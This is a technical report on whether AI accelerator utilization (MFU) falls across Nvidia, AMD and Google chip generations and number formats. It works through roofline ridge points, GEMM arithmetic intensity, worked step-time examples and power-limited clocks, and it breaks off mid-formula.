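# Does the achievable utilization of AI accelerators fall as matrix throughput outgrows memory and software?

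## What utilization means and why it might fall

Training a large language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices of numbers, and AI accelerators are chips that specialize in this operation. The best documented are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The maker publishes each chip's peak throughput, the most arithmetic operations it can do per second, but no training run reaches this peak. The usual measure of how close a run comes is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the rate of useful operations the run achieves divided by the peak. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

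Each new generation of chips, and each step to a smaller number format, has raised peak throughput faster than it has improved some of the other things a training run needs. Whether MFU must therefore stagnate or fall depends on what else is in the chip. The answer matters to people who forecast training compute, since they commonly multiply peak throughput by an assumed MFU.

### Inside a GPU

Two Nvidia chips recur in this report: the H100, from the Hopper generation, and its successor, the B200, from the Blackwell generation. The H100 has 132 nearly independent processors, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and the B200 has 148. *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of Google's online textbook How To Scale Your Model, describes each SM as four identical quadrants. Each quadrant has a tensor core, which multiplies small matrices, and a set of ordinary arithmetic units, which handle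 one number per lane and do the other work, such as sums, scalings and activation functions. The tensor cores supply nearly all of the chip's peak throughput. On an H100 they can do 990 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s) in a 16-bit format, compared with 66 for the ordinary units.

A much smaller part of each SM, the exponential unit (Nvidia calls it the special function unit, SFU, or MUFU), computes exponentials. Language models need it for attention, the step in which each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on other tokens in the text. Attention scores every pair of tokens and then applies softmax, which turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that this unit produces 16 results per clock cycle in each SM on both the H100 and the B200, while the tensor cores do thousands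 of operations in the same cycle.

The chip's main memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), holds the model's weights, gradients and intermediate results. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, and a B200 has 192 gigabytes at 8 terabytes per second. Both are far too slow to supply the tensor cores with new data for every operation. So a kernel (a program that runs one operation, or several fused together, on the GPU) copies a tile of each matrix into shared memory, a small fast store inside the SM, and reuses it many times before fetching the next. The possible reuse varies widely between operations and is measured by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. Adding two vectors of 32-bit numbers takes one operation for every 12 bytes. Multiplying two square 16-bit matrices 4,096 numbers wide takes more than 1,300 operations per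 byte, if each matrix crosses from HBM only once. When arithmetic intensity is low, the tensor cores sit idle until data arrives from memory.

Large models also need many GPUs, which must exchange results. Nvidia's NVLink connects 8 GPUs in an ordinary server, or 72 in the rack-sized NVL72 system. Each connected group is called an NVLink domain, and traffic between domains travels over slower networks.

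### Number formats and kinds of model

Most training has used BF16, a 16-bit format. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits and FP4 in 4. Halving the width roughly doubles the number of operations the same tensor cores can do per second and halves the bytes to move. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) dates Nvidia's support for BF16 to the Ampere generation (the A100, which preceded the H100), for FP8 to the next generation, Hopper, and for FP4 to the one after that, Blackwell.

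A 4-bit number has only 16 possible codes. The usual FP4 layout uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, and its largest magnitude is 6. Training in such a coarse format works only if small blocks of numbers share a scale factor that adjusts the range of representable values to fit them. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. In NVFP4, 16 numbers share a finer 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix has one additional scale. MXFP8 applies the same idea to 8-bit numbers. Finding the largest value in each block, converting the numbers and packing them is extra work that does not run on the tensor cores.

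Utilization also depends on the model. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model routes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The test case in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (Hu, 2026), for example, is an MoE model with about 27 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for any one token. Routing tokens and sending them between GPUs that hold different experts takes time during which the GPUs may do no matrix multiplication. An MoE model with many small experts therefore usually has a lower MFU than a dense model on the same hardware, so comparing a dense model on an old chip with an MoE model on a new one gives weak evidence about the chips.

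### The formula

For training, MFU is approximately

$$\text{MFU} \approx \frac{6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens per second per chip}}{\text{peak throughput per chip}}$$

The numerator is the delivered throughput. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks the 6 into 2 × 3. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the 2. Training runs a forward pass and then a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation, which gives the 3. For an MoE model, only the active parameters count, so using the total for the 27-billion-parameter model would overstate its MFU nearly sevenfold.

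The shortcut leaves out the multiplications inside attention, whose cost per token grows with the length of the text. In a standard transformer, they increase the count by a fraction of about *s*/6*h*, where *s* is the sequence length in tokens and *h* is the width of the model, or roughly a sixth when the two are equal. Developers differ on whether to include them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) omits them because they made up only about 2% of that model's operations. Newer architectures make the counting harder, and Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, found that two training frameworks did it incorrectly.

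MFU also excludes repeated work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) separate the operations the model requires from those the hardware executes, and divide the rate of each by the hardware's peak rate. The second ratio is hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU). A run that repeats its entire forward pass executes about 8 operations per parameter and token where the model requires 6, so its HFU is a third higher than its MFU, even though the repeated work does not advance training.

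For example, a dense model with 10 billion parameters needs 6 × 10 billion = 60 billion operations per token. If each chip processes 5,000 tokens per second, it delivers 300 TFLOP/s. If the chip's BF16 peak is 1,000 TFLOP/s, close to an H100's, MFU is 30%.

Now suppose the run did its multiplications in FP8, for which the same chip has a peak of 2,000 TFLOP/s. The same 300 TFLOP/s is then 15% of peak instead of 30%, because the FP8 peak is twice as high. Both percentages are valid, but they need different names. This run has a BF16 MFU of 30% and an FP8 MFU of 15%. An FP4 run on a B200 could correctly have a BF16 MFU above 100%, because the chip's FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak.

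Publications use different peaks to calculate MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) divides by the peak of the format in use. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of training and serving systems, always divides by the BF16 peak. An MFU reported without naming the format can be off by a factor of two or four.

### Dense and sparse peaks

The peak throughput listed on data sheets can change calculated utilization by another factor of two. Since Ampere, Nvidia's tensor cores have had a mode that skips half of the multiplications when two of every four weights are zero, and the headline figure is often the doubled throughput for this mode. Ordinary training multiplies full matrices and cannot use the mode, so utilization should be calculated against the dense peak.

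| Chip | Format | Dense peak (TFLOP/s) | "Sparse" peak (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | BF16 | 990 | 1,980 |
| H100 | FP8 | 1,980 | 3,960 |
| B200 | BF16 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| B200 | FP8 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B200 | FP4 | 9,000 | 18,000 |

The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the distinction between sparse and dense peaks a recurring source of confusion. *FastGRPO* (2025), for instance, gives the BF16 peak of the H200, a chip with the H100's arithmetic and more memory, as 1,979 TFLOP/s, which is the sparse figure. Using it as the denominator would halve the apparent utilization. The mistake is hard to spot from the number alone, because an H100's sparse BF16 peak equals its dense FP8 peak. The 15% in the example above could therefore come from an FP8 run measured against the correct peak or a BF16 run measured against the sparse one.

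Even the dense peak is an idealized figure, reached only if every tensor core works in every cycle and the chip runs at its maximum boost clock. Pedersen and colleagues explain that, in practice, power and temperature limits keep pushing the clock down. MFU also differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display. The cloud provider CoreWeave warns its customers that this reading is only the share of time in which some kernel is running, however little arithmetic that kernel does.

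### The argument for falling utilization

The core argument is that when only one part of a process speeds up, that part accounts for a smaller share of the total time. If a training step takes 100 milliseconds, with the tensor cores working at peak for 60 and idle for the other 40 while the chip does something else, MFU is 60%. If a new chip doubles matrix throughput and changes nothing else, the step takes 30 + 40 = 70 milliseconds and MFU falls to 43%. Another doubling cuts the step to 55 milliseconds and MFU to 27%. The step can never take less than 40 milliseconds, however fast the tensor cores become.

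Good software can run the two parts at the same time. With perfect overlap, the original step would take 60 milliseconds and the tensor cores would never idle. After one doubling of their throughput, the tensor cores would need 30 milliseconds but the other work would still need 40, so MFU would drop to 75%. Overlap postpones the decline and makes it shallower, but preventing it requires speeding up the other work in proportion.

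There are three reasons to think that the other work will not keep up, and the oldest is memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that computing performance has tended to outgrow off-chip memory bandwidth, and they warn that this could keep GPUs from reaching their peak. *FengHuang* (2025) describes a shortage of bytes per operation that worsens with successive GPU generations. As peak throughput rises relative to bandwidth, so does the ridge point, the arithmetic intensity above which arithmetic rather than memory limits an operation's speed. *FengHuang* is about inference, however, where the shortage matters most because a model that generates text one token at a time does very little arithmetic for each weight it reads from memory. Training uses each weight it reads for thousands of tokens, so there the bandwidth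 argument applies mainly to weight updates and to the low-intensity steps between the large multiplications, such as normalizations and additions. Smaller number formats also shrink the data along with the arithmetic, provided the data are stored in memory in the smaller format.

The second reason is that some parts of the SM have sped up more than others. According to Zadouri and colleagues, Nvidia doubled each SM's tensor-core throughput per clock cycle from Hopper to Blackwell but didn't speed up the exponential unit or increase shared-memory bandwidth. They see this as a general pattern in chip design. Area and power are scarce, so designers give them to the component that does the most work, which is the matrix unit. If this continues, softmax and shared-memory traffic will take a growing share of the time. But designers can also speed up the units that have become bottlenecks. Nvidia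 doubled the exponential unit's speed for key attention instructions in Blackwell Ultra, a later version of Blackwell. Hu's paper on polynomials cites Nvidia's figures for the Rubin generation, in which exponentials in 16-bit formats speed up fourfold while matrix throughput per cycle doubles.

Utilization might also fall because kernels written for one generation do not carry over easily to the next. Blackwell's tensor cores work on larger tiles than Hopper's and write their results to a new kind of on-chip memory, and Hopper's matrix instructions do not run on Blackwell, so programmers had to redesign the fastest kernels. Until programmers finish this kind of work, a new chip with a very high peak but weak kernels can be slower than an older chip with good ones. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* mentions this possibility in its definition of the term.

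New number formats also add work around each multiplication, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) describes this work for FP4 training. A layer performs three matrix multiplications per step, one forward and two backward. These read the same matrices in different orientations, so the software must prepare differently packed copies. NVFP4 also uses a scale for the whole matrix, so packing cannot start until the chip has found the matrix's largest value. If separate kernels do these jobs and each sends its results through HBM, the extra work can cancel the gain from the faster multiplication.

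Immature software is a temporary problem for any single chip. It can cause a lasting decline in utilization only if new chips and formats arrive before programmers have caught up with the old ones. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presents a more optimistic view from Dan Fu, who leads the company's kernel research. He thinks today's chips are badly underused, but that designing software and hardware together can recover much of the loss. Together AI has an interest in this being true.

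### Three claims to test

"Utilization is falling" runs together several statements that could be true or false independently of one another. Three are worth separating.

1. The generation claim: with the model and the number format fixed, MFU falls from one chip generation to the next.
2. The format claim: on one chip, MFU at the format's own peak falls with each step to a smaller format.
3. The software claim: on one chip and in one format, better software does not recover the loss.

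A B200 has 2.27 times the BF16 peak of an H100, so the generation claim fails for a given model if the B200 trains it at least 2.27 times as fast in BF16. The format claim fails if FP8 at least doubles the speed of BF16 on the same chip, or if FP4 quadruples it. Those format thresholds are hard to meet because any part of the training step that stays in BF16, or never used the tensor cores, lowers the overall speedup. Testing the software claim takes repeated measurements on one chip over months or years. Software improvement also complicates the generation claim, since a comparison made in a new chip's first months sets its unfinished kernels against the older chip's mature ones.

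None of the three claims implies that training gets slower. If switching the earlier 10-billion-parameter model from BF16 to FP8 raises its training speed from 5,000 to 8,000 tokens per second, delivered throughput rises from 300 to 480 TFLOP/s. MFU, measured against each format's own peak, falls from 30% to 24%, but the run finishes in five eighths of the time. Delivered throughput is peak throughput multiplied by MFU, so when the peak doubles, MFU has to fall by more than half before the new chip or format is slower than the old one.

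## Evidence from chip specifications

The argument for falling utilization assumes that matrix arithmetic has outgrown the rest of the chip. Manufacturers publish enough numbers to check this for memory bandwidth, links between chips and ordinary arithmetic units. The evidence is mixed. Memory bandwidth has roughly kept up with the tensor cores' BF16 throughput since the H100, and most of the growing imbalance comes from FP8 and FP4.

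### The roofline model

Engineers usually compare arithmetic with memory by means of the roofline model, which sets two ceilings on the speed of an operation. One is the chip's peak throughput. The other is memory bandwidth multiplied by the operation's arithmetic intensity, since data arriving at a given rate can feed only so much arithmetic:

$$\text{attainable throughput} = \min(\text{peak throughput},\ \text{arithmetic intensity} \times \text{memory bandwidth})$$

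The two ceilings meet at the ridge point. On an H100 in BF16, that is 990 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. A kernel that does 100 operations per byte can reach at most 335 trillion operations per second, about a third of peak, however well it is written, while one that does 600 can in principle reach the peak. If a new chip has a higher ridge point, some kernels that could reach the old chip's peak cannot reach the new one's.

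The table below gives dense figures per GPU, some of which had to be calculated from published specifications. The GB200 and GB300 are rack versions of Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, and Rubin is the generation after them. Nvidia lists 10,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 for the GB200, but that is the sparse figure for a pair of GPUs, so the dense figure for one is 2,500. The GB300 row is derived from totals for a 72-GPU rack in Glenn Lockwood's public notes on supercomputing hardware. The Rubin row follows Nvidia's current specifications. Link bandwidth is for NVLink and counts both directions.

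| GPU | BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | FP8 peak | FP4 peak | HBM (TB/s) | NVLink (TB/s) | BF16 ridge (operations per byte) | FP8 ridge | FP4 ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 (FP16) | – | – | 0.90 | 0.3 | 139 | – | – |
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | – | – | 2.04 | 0.6 | 153 | – | – |
| H100 | 990 | 1,980 | – | 3.35 | 0.9 | 295 | 591 | – |
| H200 | 990 | 1,980 | – | 4.8 | 0.9 | 206 | 412 | – |
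| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 281 | 563 | 1,125 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 313 | 625 | 1,250 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 313 | 625 | 1,875 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 208 | 911 | 1,823 |

Sources differ on the peak throughput they use to calculate MFU. The cloud company Verda lists the GB200's BF16 peak as 2,250 TFLOP/s, the same as the B200's. The MFU of a GB200 run is therefore about 11% higher when calculated with Verda's figure than with Nvidia's.

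### Memory bandwidth in BF16 and in smaller formats

In 16-bit arithmetic, the premise describes one step well, from the A100 to the H100, when the ridge point nearly doubled, but only when measured from the later A100. The first version, with 40 gigabytes of slower memory, had a ridge point of about 201, so the rise from it to the H100 was less than 50%. The H200 then reversed most of the increase, because Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic throughput but fitted faster memory, which lowered the ridge point to 206.

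The BF16 ridge point hardly changed from the H100 to the B200, because peak throughput grew 2.27-fold and memory bandwidth grew 2.39-fold. Tirumala and Wong (2024), presenting Blackwell for Nvidia at the Hot Chips conference, reported that each SM performs 4,096 dense multiply-adds per clock cycle, up from 2,048 on Hopper. That doubling and a 12% increase in the number of SMs account for nearly all of the gain in peak throughput. Bandwidth grew because the memory bus became 1.6 times as wide (two 4,096-bit buses in place of one 5,120-bit bus) and each of its lines runs about 1.5 times as fast, according to the comparison in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*.

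From the V100 to Rubin, peak 16-bit throughput rose 32-fold and memory bandwidth 21-fold, so the ridge point rose by only half over five generations. If each chip instead runs in the smallest format it supports, peak throughput rose 280-fold and the ridge point rose about 13-fold, from 139 to 1,823. The GB300 is the clearest example of a ridge point rising through a smaller format alone. It has the same bandwidth and the same BF16 and FP8 peaks as the GB200 but 1.5 times the FP4 throughput, so only its FP4 ridge point is higher.

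AMD publishes comparable figures for its accelerators, as does Google for its own AI chip, the TPU. These figures can be used to check whether the pattern is limited to Nvidia.

| Chip | BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | FP8 peak | HBM (TB/s) | BF16 ridge | FP8 ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 2,615 | 5.3 | 247 | 493 |
| AMD MI355X | 2,517 | 5,033 | 8.0 | 315 | 629 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | – | 2.77 | 166 | – |
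| TPU Ironwood | 2,307 | 4,614 | 7.38 | 313 | 625 |

Here the BF16 ridge point did rise, by about a quarter at AMD and by nearly 90% at Google. But both companies' ridge points started below the H100's and ended almost equal to the GB200's. That looks more like three makers settling on a similar balance of compute and memory bandwidth than like bandwidth falling ever further behind. Google's ridge point also fell at one step. Trillium, a smaller TPU released between the two in the table, has a BF16 ridge point of about 560, well above its successor's. FP8 doubles the ridge point at both companies, as it does at Nvidia.

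### What a higher ridge point does to matrix multiplication

Even with a ridge point as high as 1,823, memory bandwidth limits only operations whose arithmetic intensity is lower than that, and the intensity of a GEMM (general matrix-matrix multiplication) grows with its size.

Suppose a GEMM multiplies a matrix of *M* rows and *K* columns by one of *K* rows and *N* columns. The result has *MN* entries, each of which takes *K* multiplications and *K* additions, so the work is 2*MNK* operations. If every number takes *b* bytes and each of the three matrices crosses between HBM and the chip exactly once, the traffic is *b*(*MK* + *KN* + *MN*) bytes. Dividing one by the other gives

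$$I = \frac{2MNK}{b\,(MK + KN + MN)} = \frac{2}{b} \cdot \frac{1}{\frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{K}}$$

For square matrices of width *n*, the arithmetic intensity is 2*n*/(3*b*), or *n*/3 in BF16, where *b* is 2. Doubling the width doubles the intensity, because the arithmetic grows with the cube of the width and the data only with its square. A square BF16 multiplication reaches the ridge point at a width of about 890 on an H100 and about 940 on a GB200. The large multiplications in a training run are many times bigger, since one dimension is the number of tokens in the batch and the others are widths of the model.

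The formula also shows why smaller formats reduce utilization less than their ridge points suggest. Going from BF16 to FP8 halves *b*, which doubles the arithmetic intensity of the multiplication. The peak also doubles, so the threshold width on an H100 is still about 890. Compute time and memory time both halve, so whichever was idle for part of the time is still idle for the same share of it.

The cancellation is exact only if all three matrices use the smaller format, but often the inputs do and the result is in BF16. A square multiplication with FP4 inputs and a BF16 output moves 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3 bytes for each position in the matrix, against 6 for all BF16, so its intensity doubles while the peak on a Blackwell chip quadruples. The shared scale factors add a little more traffic, half a bit per number in NVFP4. The threshold width on a GB200 then rises to about 1,900, but the matrices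 in large models are still well above it. Multiplying a batch of 16,384 tokens by an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix in the same formats takes nearly 6,000 operations per byte, more than three times the highest FP4 ridge point in the table.

Memory can limit multiplications with thin matrices, because the smallest of the three dimensions dominates the sum in the formula. In an MoE model, one dimension is the number of tokens that the router sends to an expert. With 256 tokens and an expert matrix of 2,048 by 7,168, the BF16 intensity is about 220, so memory caps the multiplication at 75% of peak on an H100 and 71% on a GB200. Developers can raise these caps by giving each expert more tokens, either with larger batches or by dividing the work differently among GPUs, but this requires more memory or communication.

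When a dense model with large matrices switches to a smaller number format, utilization falls mainly because some operations don't use the new format. Normalizations, additions between layers, softmax and the optimizer's weight updates usually stay in 16 or 32 bits, so they move as many bytes as before and take just as long.

### Rubin

Nvidia designed Rubin with far more memory bandwidth than Blackwell, which could have ended the drift. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) reported that the target rose from 13 TB/s to about 22 TB/s by January 2026, as Nvidia tried to stay ahead of AMD's MI455X. Nvidia's description of the architecture still gave "up to 22 TB/s" in July. At the end of October, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the company had quietly edited the specifications. According to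 the Hungarian site PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s per GPU and NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3.0 TB/s, while the compute figures stayed the same. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* had earlier attributed a lower target to what the memory suppliers, SK hynix and Samsung, could deliver.

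Even after the cut, Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of a GB200. Whether that reverses the trend depends on the number format, because the tensor cores sped up more in some formats than in others. SemiAnalysis puts the gain over the GB200 at roughly 3.5-fold in dense FP8 and FP4 and 1.6-fold in 16-bit arithmetic. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that in FP8 and FP4, each tensor-core instruction now takes in twice as much data along the *K* dimension, so a multiplication that looped four times on Blackwell loops twice. The BF16 gain is about what the increase in SMs, from 148 on the B200 to 224 on Rubin, would give without any doubling.

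| Format | GB200 ridge | Rubin ridge at 22 TB/s | Rubin ridge at 19.2 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 313 | 182 | 208 |
| FP8 | 625 | 795 | 911 |
| FP4 | 1,250 | 1,591 | 1,823 |

Rubin's ridge point drops by a third in BF16, back to the level of the H200. In FP8 and FP4 it rises by nearly half, and would have risen by about a quarter even with 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Rubin's FP4 ridge point is about the same as that of the GB300, whose FP4 peak was already higher. The eight-GPU server version has less memory bandwidth per GPU than the rack version. According to PCWPlus, the server's total is 130 TB/s, down from 176 TB/s, or about 16 TB/s per GPU.

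Rubin also breaks the rule that halving the number width doubles the peak. Its FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak, but switching to FP8 at most halves the size of the data. The two effects therefore no longer cancel in the GEMM formula, and the threshold width for square matrices rises from about 620 in BF16 to about 1,370 in FP8. The expert with 256 tokens, which could reach 71% of peak in either format on a GB200, can reach the full BF16 peak on Rubin but only 48% of the FP8 peak. To keep MFU from falling, FP8 must now speed up training 4.4-fold over BF16, instead of twofold. Any matrix multiplications that developers leave in BF16 for accuracy will therefore lower the MFU of FP8 training more on Rubin than on any earlier chip.

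### Links and ordinary arithmetic

Memory bandwidth is the most published of the other resources, but two more appear in the specifications, and they have kept up less well.

Matrix throughput has outgrown NVLink bandwidth, with the 16-bit peak per GPU rising 32-fold from the V100 to Rubin while bandwidth rose tenfold. For every byte that NVLink can carry, an A100 can do about 520 operations in BF16, an H100 1,100 and a GB200 1,390. Rubin's figure is slightly lower than the GB200's in BF16 but twice as high in FP8, at about 5,800 compared with 2,800.

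The larger NVLink domain, however, favors higher utilization. In an ordinary H100 server, NVLink connects only eight GPUs, and traffic to any others crosses a network connection of typically 0.1 TB/s, counting both directions. In an NVL72 rack, the same traffic travels over NVLink at 1.8 TB/s. For an MoE model whose experts are spread over dozens of GPUs, that 18-fold improvement may matter more than any change in bandwidth per operation.

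Nvidia's own projections imply that model FLOPs utilization (MFU) could rise or fall between chip generations. The company projects that the GB200 will train an MoE model with 1.8 trillion parameters four times as fast as the H100, using about 32,800 GPUs in either case. The GB200's peak throughput is only 2.5 times as high in the same format, so a fourfold gain would mean that MFU rises by about 60%. For Rubin, Nvidia projects that a 10-trillion-parameter MoE model will need a quarter as many GPUs as on the GB200. If both runs use FP8, or both use FP4, MFU would rise by about 14%. If the GB200 run uses FP8 and the Rubin run uses FP4, the peak is seven times as high and MFU would fall by over 40%. Nvidia does not say which formats it assumes. These are sales projections and weak evidence of what customers will achieve, but even Nvidia's optimistic case is compatible with falling utilization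 if the format changes.

Matrix throughput most clearly outgrew ordinary arithmetic between Hopper and Blackwell. The 32-bit peak of the ordinary arithmetic units rose from 19.5 TFLOP/s on the A100 to 67 on the H100, 80 on the GB200 and 130 on Rubin. The ratio of the 16-bit tensor-core peak to this ordinary peak was about 16 on the A100 and 15 on the H100, so Pedersen and colleagues are not quite right that the gap has widened with every generation. The ratio then doubled to 31 on the GB200, as the tensor-core peak grew 2.5-fold and the ordinary peak only 1.2-fold. On Rubin the ratio is again 31 in BF16, but in FP8 it more than doubles, from about 62 on the GB200 to 135.

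How much this matters depends on how programmers arrange the work. Adding two BF16 vectors takes one operation per 6 bytes, so memory bandwidth limits the speed on every chip, and the step gets the full 2.4-fold speedup from Blackwell's higher bandwidth. But good kernels fuse many small steps to avoid reading and writing memory between them, so they do more arithmetic on each byte. The ordinary units' own ridge point fell from 20 operations per byte on the H100 to 10 on the GB200 and 7 on Rubin. A fused kernel that does 15 operations per byte is therefore limited by memory bandwidth on an H100 but by arithmetic on a GB200.

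### A worked example

The case for falling utilization depends on a calculation that uses these specifications. In a hypothetical BF16 training step on an H100 that takes 100 milliseconds, GEMMs take 70 milliseconds and run at 80% of peak, and everything else takes the remaining 30, with no overlap. MFU is 0.7 × 80% = 56%.

On a chip like the GB200, the GEMMs in the same run speed up 2.5-fold, in line with peak throughput, and take 28 milliseconds. If the other work speeds up 2.4-fold, in line with memory bandwidth, it takes 12.5 milliseconds. The step then takes 40.5 milliseconds, and the GEMMs take up 69% of it instead of 70%. MFU barely falls, to 55%.

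Switching the GEMMs to FP8 halves their time again, to 14 milliseconds, but the other work still takes 12.5 milliseconds, and MFU is 42%. With FP4, the GEMMs take 7 milliseconds, less than the other work, and MFU falls to 29%.

MFU would be much lower if the other work barely sped up. The exponential unit, for example, has the same rate per SM on the B200 as on the H100, so its total throughput rises only about 1.1-fold, from the larger number of SMs. If all the other work sped up by only that much, it would take 27 milliseconds, and MFU would fall to 41% in BF16, even without a change of number format.

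| Chip and format | GEMMs (ms) | Other work (ms) | Step (ms) | MFU at the format's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 56% |
| H100, FP8 | 35 | 30 | 65 | 43% |
| GB200-like, BF16 | 28 | 12.5 | 40.5 | 55% |
| GB200-like, FP8 | 14 | 12.5 | 26.5 | 42% |
| GB200-like, FP4 | 7 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 29% |
| GB200-like, BF16, other work only 1.1 times as fast | 28 | 27.3 | 55.3 | 41% |
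| Rubin-like, BF16 | 17.5 | 5.2 | 22.7 | 62% |
| Rubin-like, FP8 | 4 | 5.2 | 9.2 | 35% |
| Rubin-like, FP4 | 2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 22% |

FP8 also lowers MFU on the H100, to 43%. Someone who compared a BF16 run on an H100 with an FP8 run on a GB200 would see MFU fall from 56% to 42% and might blame the chip, although the change of format accounts for almost all of the drop. The Rubin rows rest on the assumption that bandwidth speeds up the other work another 2.4-fold. Utilization then rises in BF16 but falls in FP8 and FP4, so the claim that utilization falls from one generation to the next could be false for one format and true for another on the same pair of chips.

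All the rows follow from one formula. If GEMMs take a share *f* of the original step and run at a fraction *u* of peak, and if peak and GEMM speed rise by a factor *g* while the other work speeds up by a factor *o*, then

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{u f}{f + (1 - f)\,\frac{g}{o}}$$

MFU depends only on the ratio of *g* to *o*. A chip that doubles the speed of every operation leaves MFU unchanged, and one that doubles only GEMM speed has the same effect on MFU as halving the width of the number format.

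The values of *f*, *u* and *o* are all guesses. If GEMMs filled 85% of the original step instead of 70%, the H100 would start at 68% utilization, and the GB200-like chip would still reach 58% in FP8 and 46% in FP4. Overlap between the two kinds of work would also soften the decline. Larger memory would too, because it lets developers repeat less of the forward pass and split the model over fewer chips. Each GPU in a GB200 has 186 gigabytes and each Rubin GPU has 288, compared with the H100's 80. On the other hand, the FP8 and FP4 rows leave out the work of finding scale factors and packing numbers, which BF16 does not need. They also assume that GEMMs run at 80% of peak on every chip and in every format, but a chip that reaches its power limit will slow its clock and fall short of that rate.

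The ridge-point calculation does not include software. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin to have an easier start than Blackwell because it can run Blackwell's kernels, though they say engineers will still have to retune or rewrite them to get full speed. They expect Feynman, the generation after Rubin, to require new kernels on the scale of the move from Hopper to Blackwell. The ridge point calculated from a chip's specifications stays the same after the chip ships, but the share of time that a training run spends below it can change a great deal over the next two years.

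## Evidence from single matrix multiplications

The worked example assumed that GEMMs run at 80% of peak on every chip and in every format. A training run does nearly all of its useful arithmetic in GEMMs, so its MFU cannot exceed the share of peak those GEMMs reach on their own. On recent chips that share is often closer to 60% than 80%, even with large matrices and good software. Much of the shortfall comes from limits on electrical power, which are not among the specifications compared so far.

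### Bare instructions and whole multiplications

The highest published utilization figures come from microbenchmarks, small programs that time one hardware feature in isolation. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) measured the B200's tensor cores at 96.3% of peak in BF16 and FP8 and 96.2% in FP4. Its tests issued matrix instructions that did not depend on one another's results, so the tensor cores never had to wait for an earlier one to finish.

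Those percentages depend on which peak is used. The two researchers calculated the peak themselves by multiplying the number of SMs, the operations per cycle and the clock rate, and their results imply a peak of about 4,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 8,000 in FP4. Nvidia publishes 4,500 and 9,000, and against those figures the same measurements are 86% of peak. The absolute numbers are also hard to trust. One table lists about 3,850 TFLOP/s for the B200 in FP8 and another lists half that, while the FP8 result for the H200 is 50% above that chip's dense peak. The test is reasonable evidence that Blackwell's tensor cores can accept work in nearly every cycle in any format, but weak evidence of how many operations they complete per second.

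A real GEMM also has to fetch tiles from HBM, pass them through the cache to shared memory and write out the result. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran ran both kinds of test in the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing. Bare instructions reached 99.6% of the B200's peak, and a complete multiplication of 32,768-wide matrices reached 80.7%. The gap may be a different size in the formats used for training, because Blackwell handles 64-bit numbers on a different path.

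In the training formats, good kernels overlap most of the data movement with arithmetic. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best libraries keep the tensor cores busy in about 95% of clock cycles on large GEMMs. When matrix dimensions do not divide evenly into tiles, the tensor cores waste some of their capacity multiplying padding. Large, well-shaped matrices leave few idle cycles to recover, and the larger loss comes from reduced clock speed.

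### How power lowers the clock

A transistor uses energy each time it switches, and a large GEMM keeps most of the chip's multipliers switching in every cycle. On a B200, power draw reaches the board's 1,000-watt limit well before the clock reaches the speed used to calculate the published peak. Firmware then lowers the clock and the supply voltage until average power is back at the limit. The tensor cores do the same number of operations per cycle but run fewer cycles per second.

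Liu and colleagues, at Imperial College London, built a model of this process. Reduced to a single clock, it is

$$P(f) = P_0 + e\,v(f)^2 f$$

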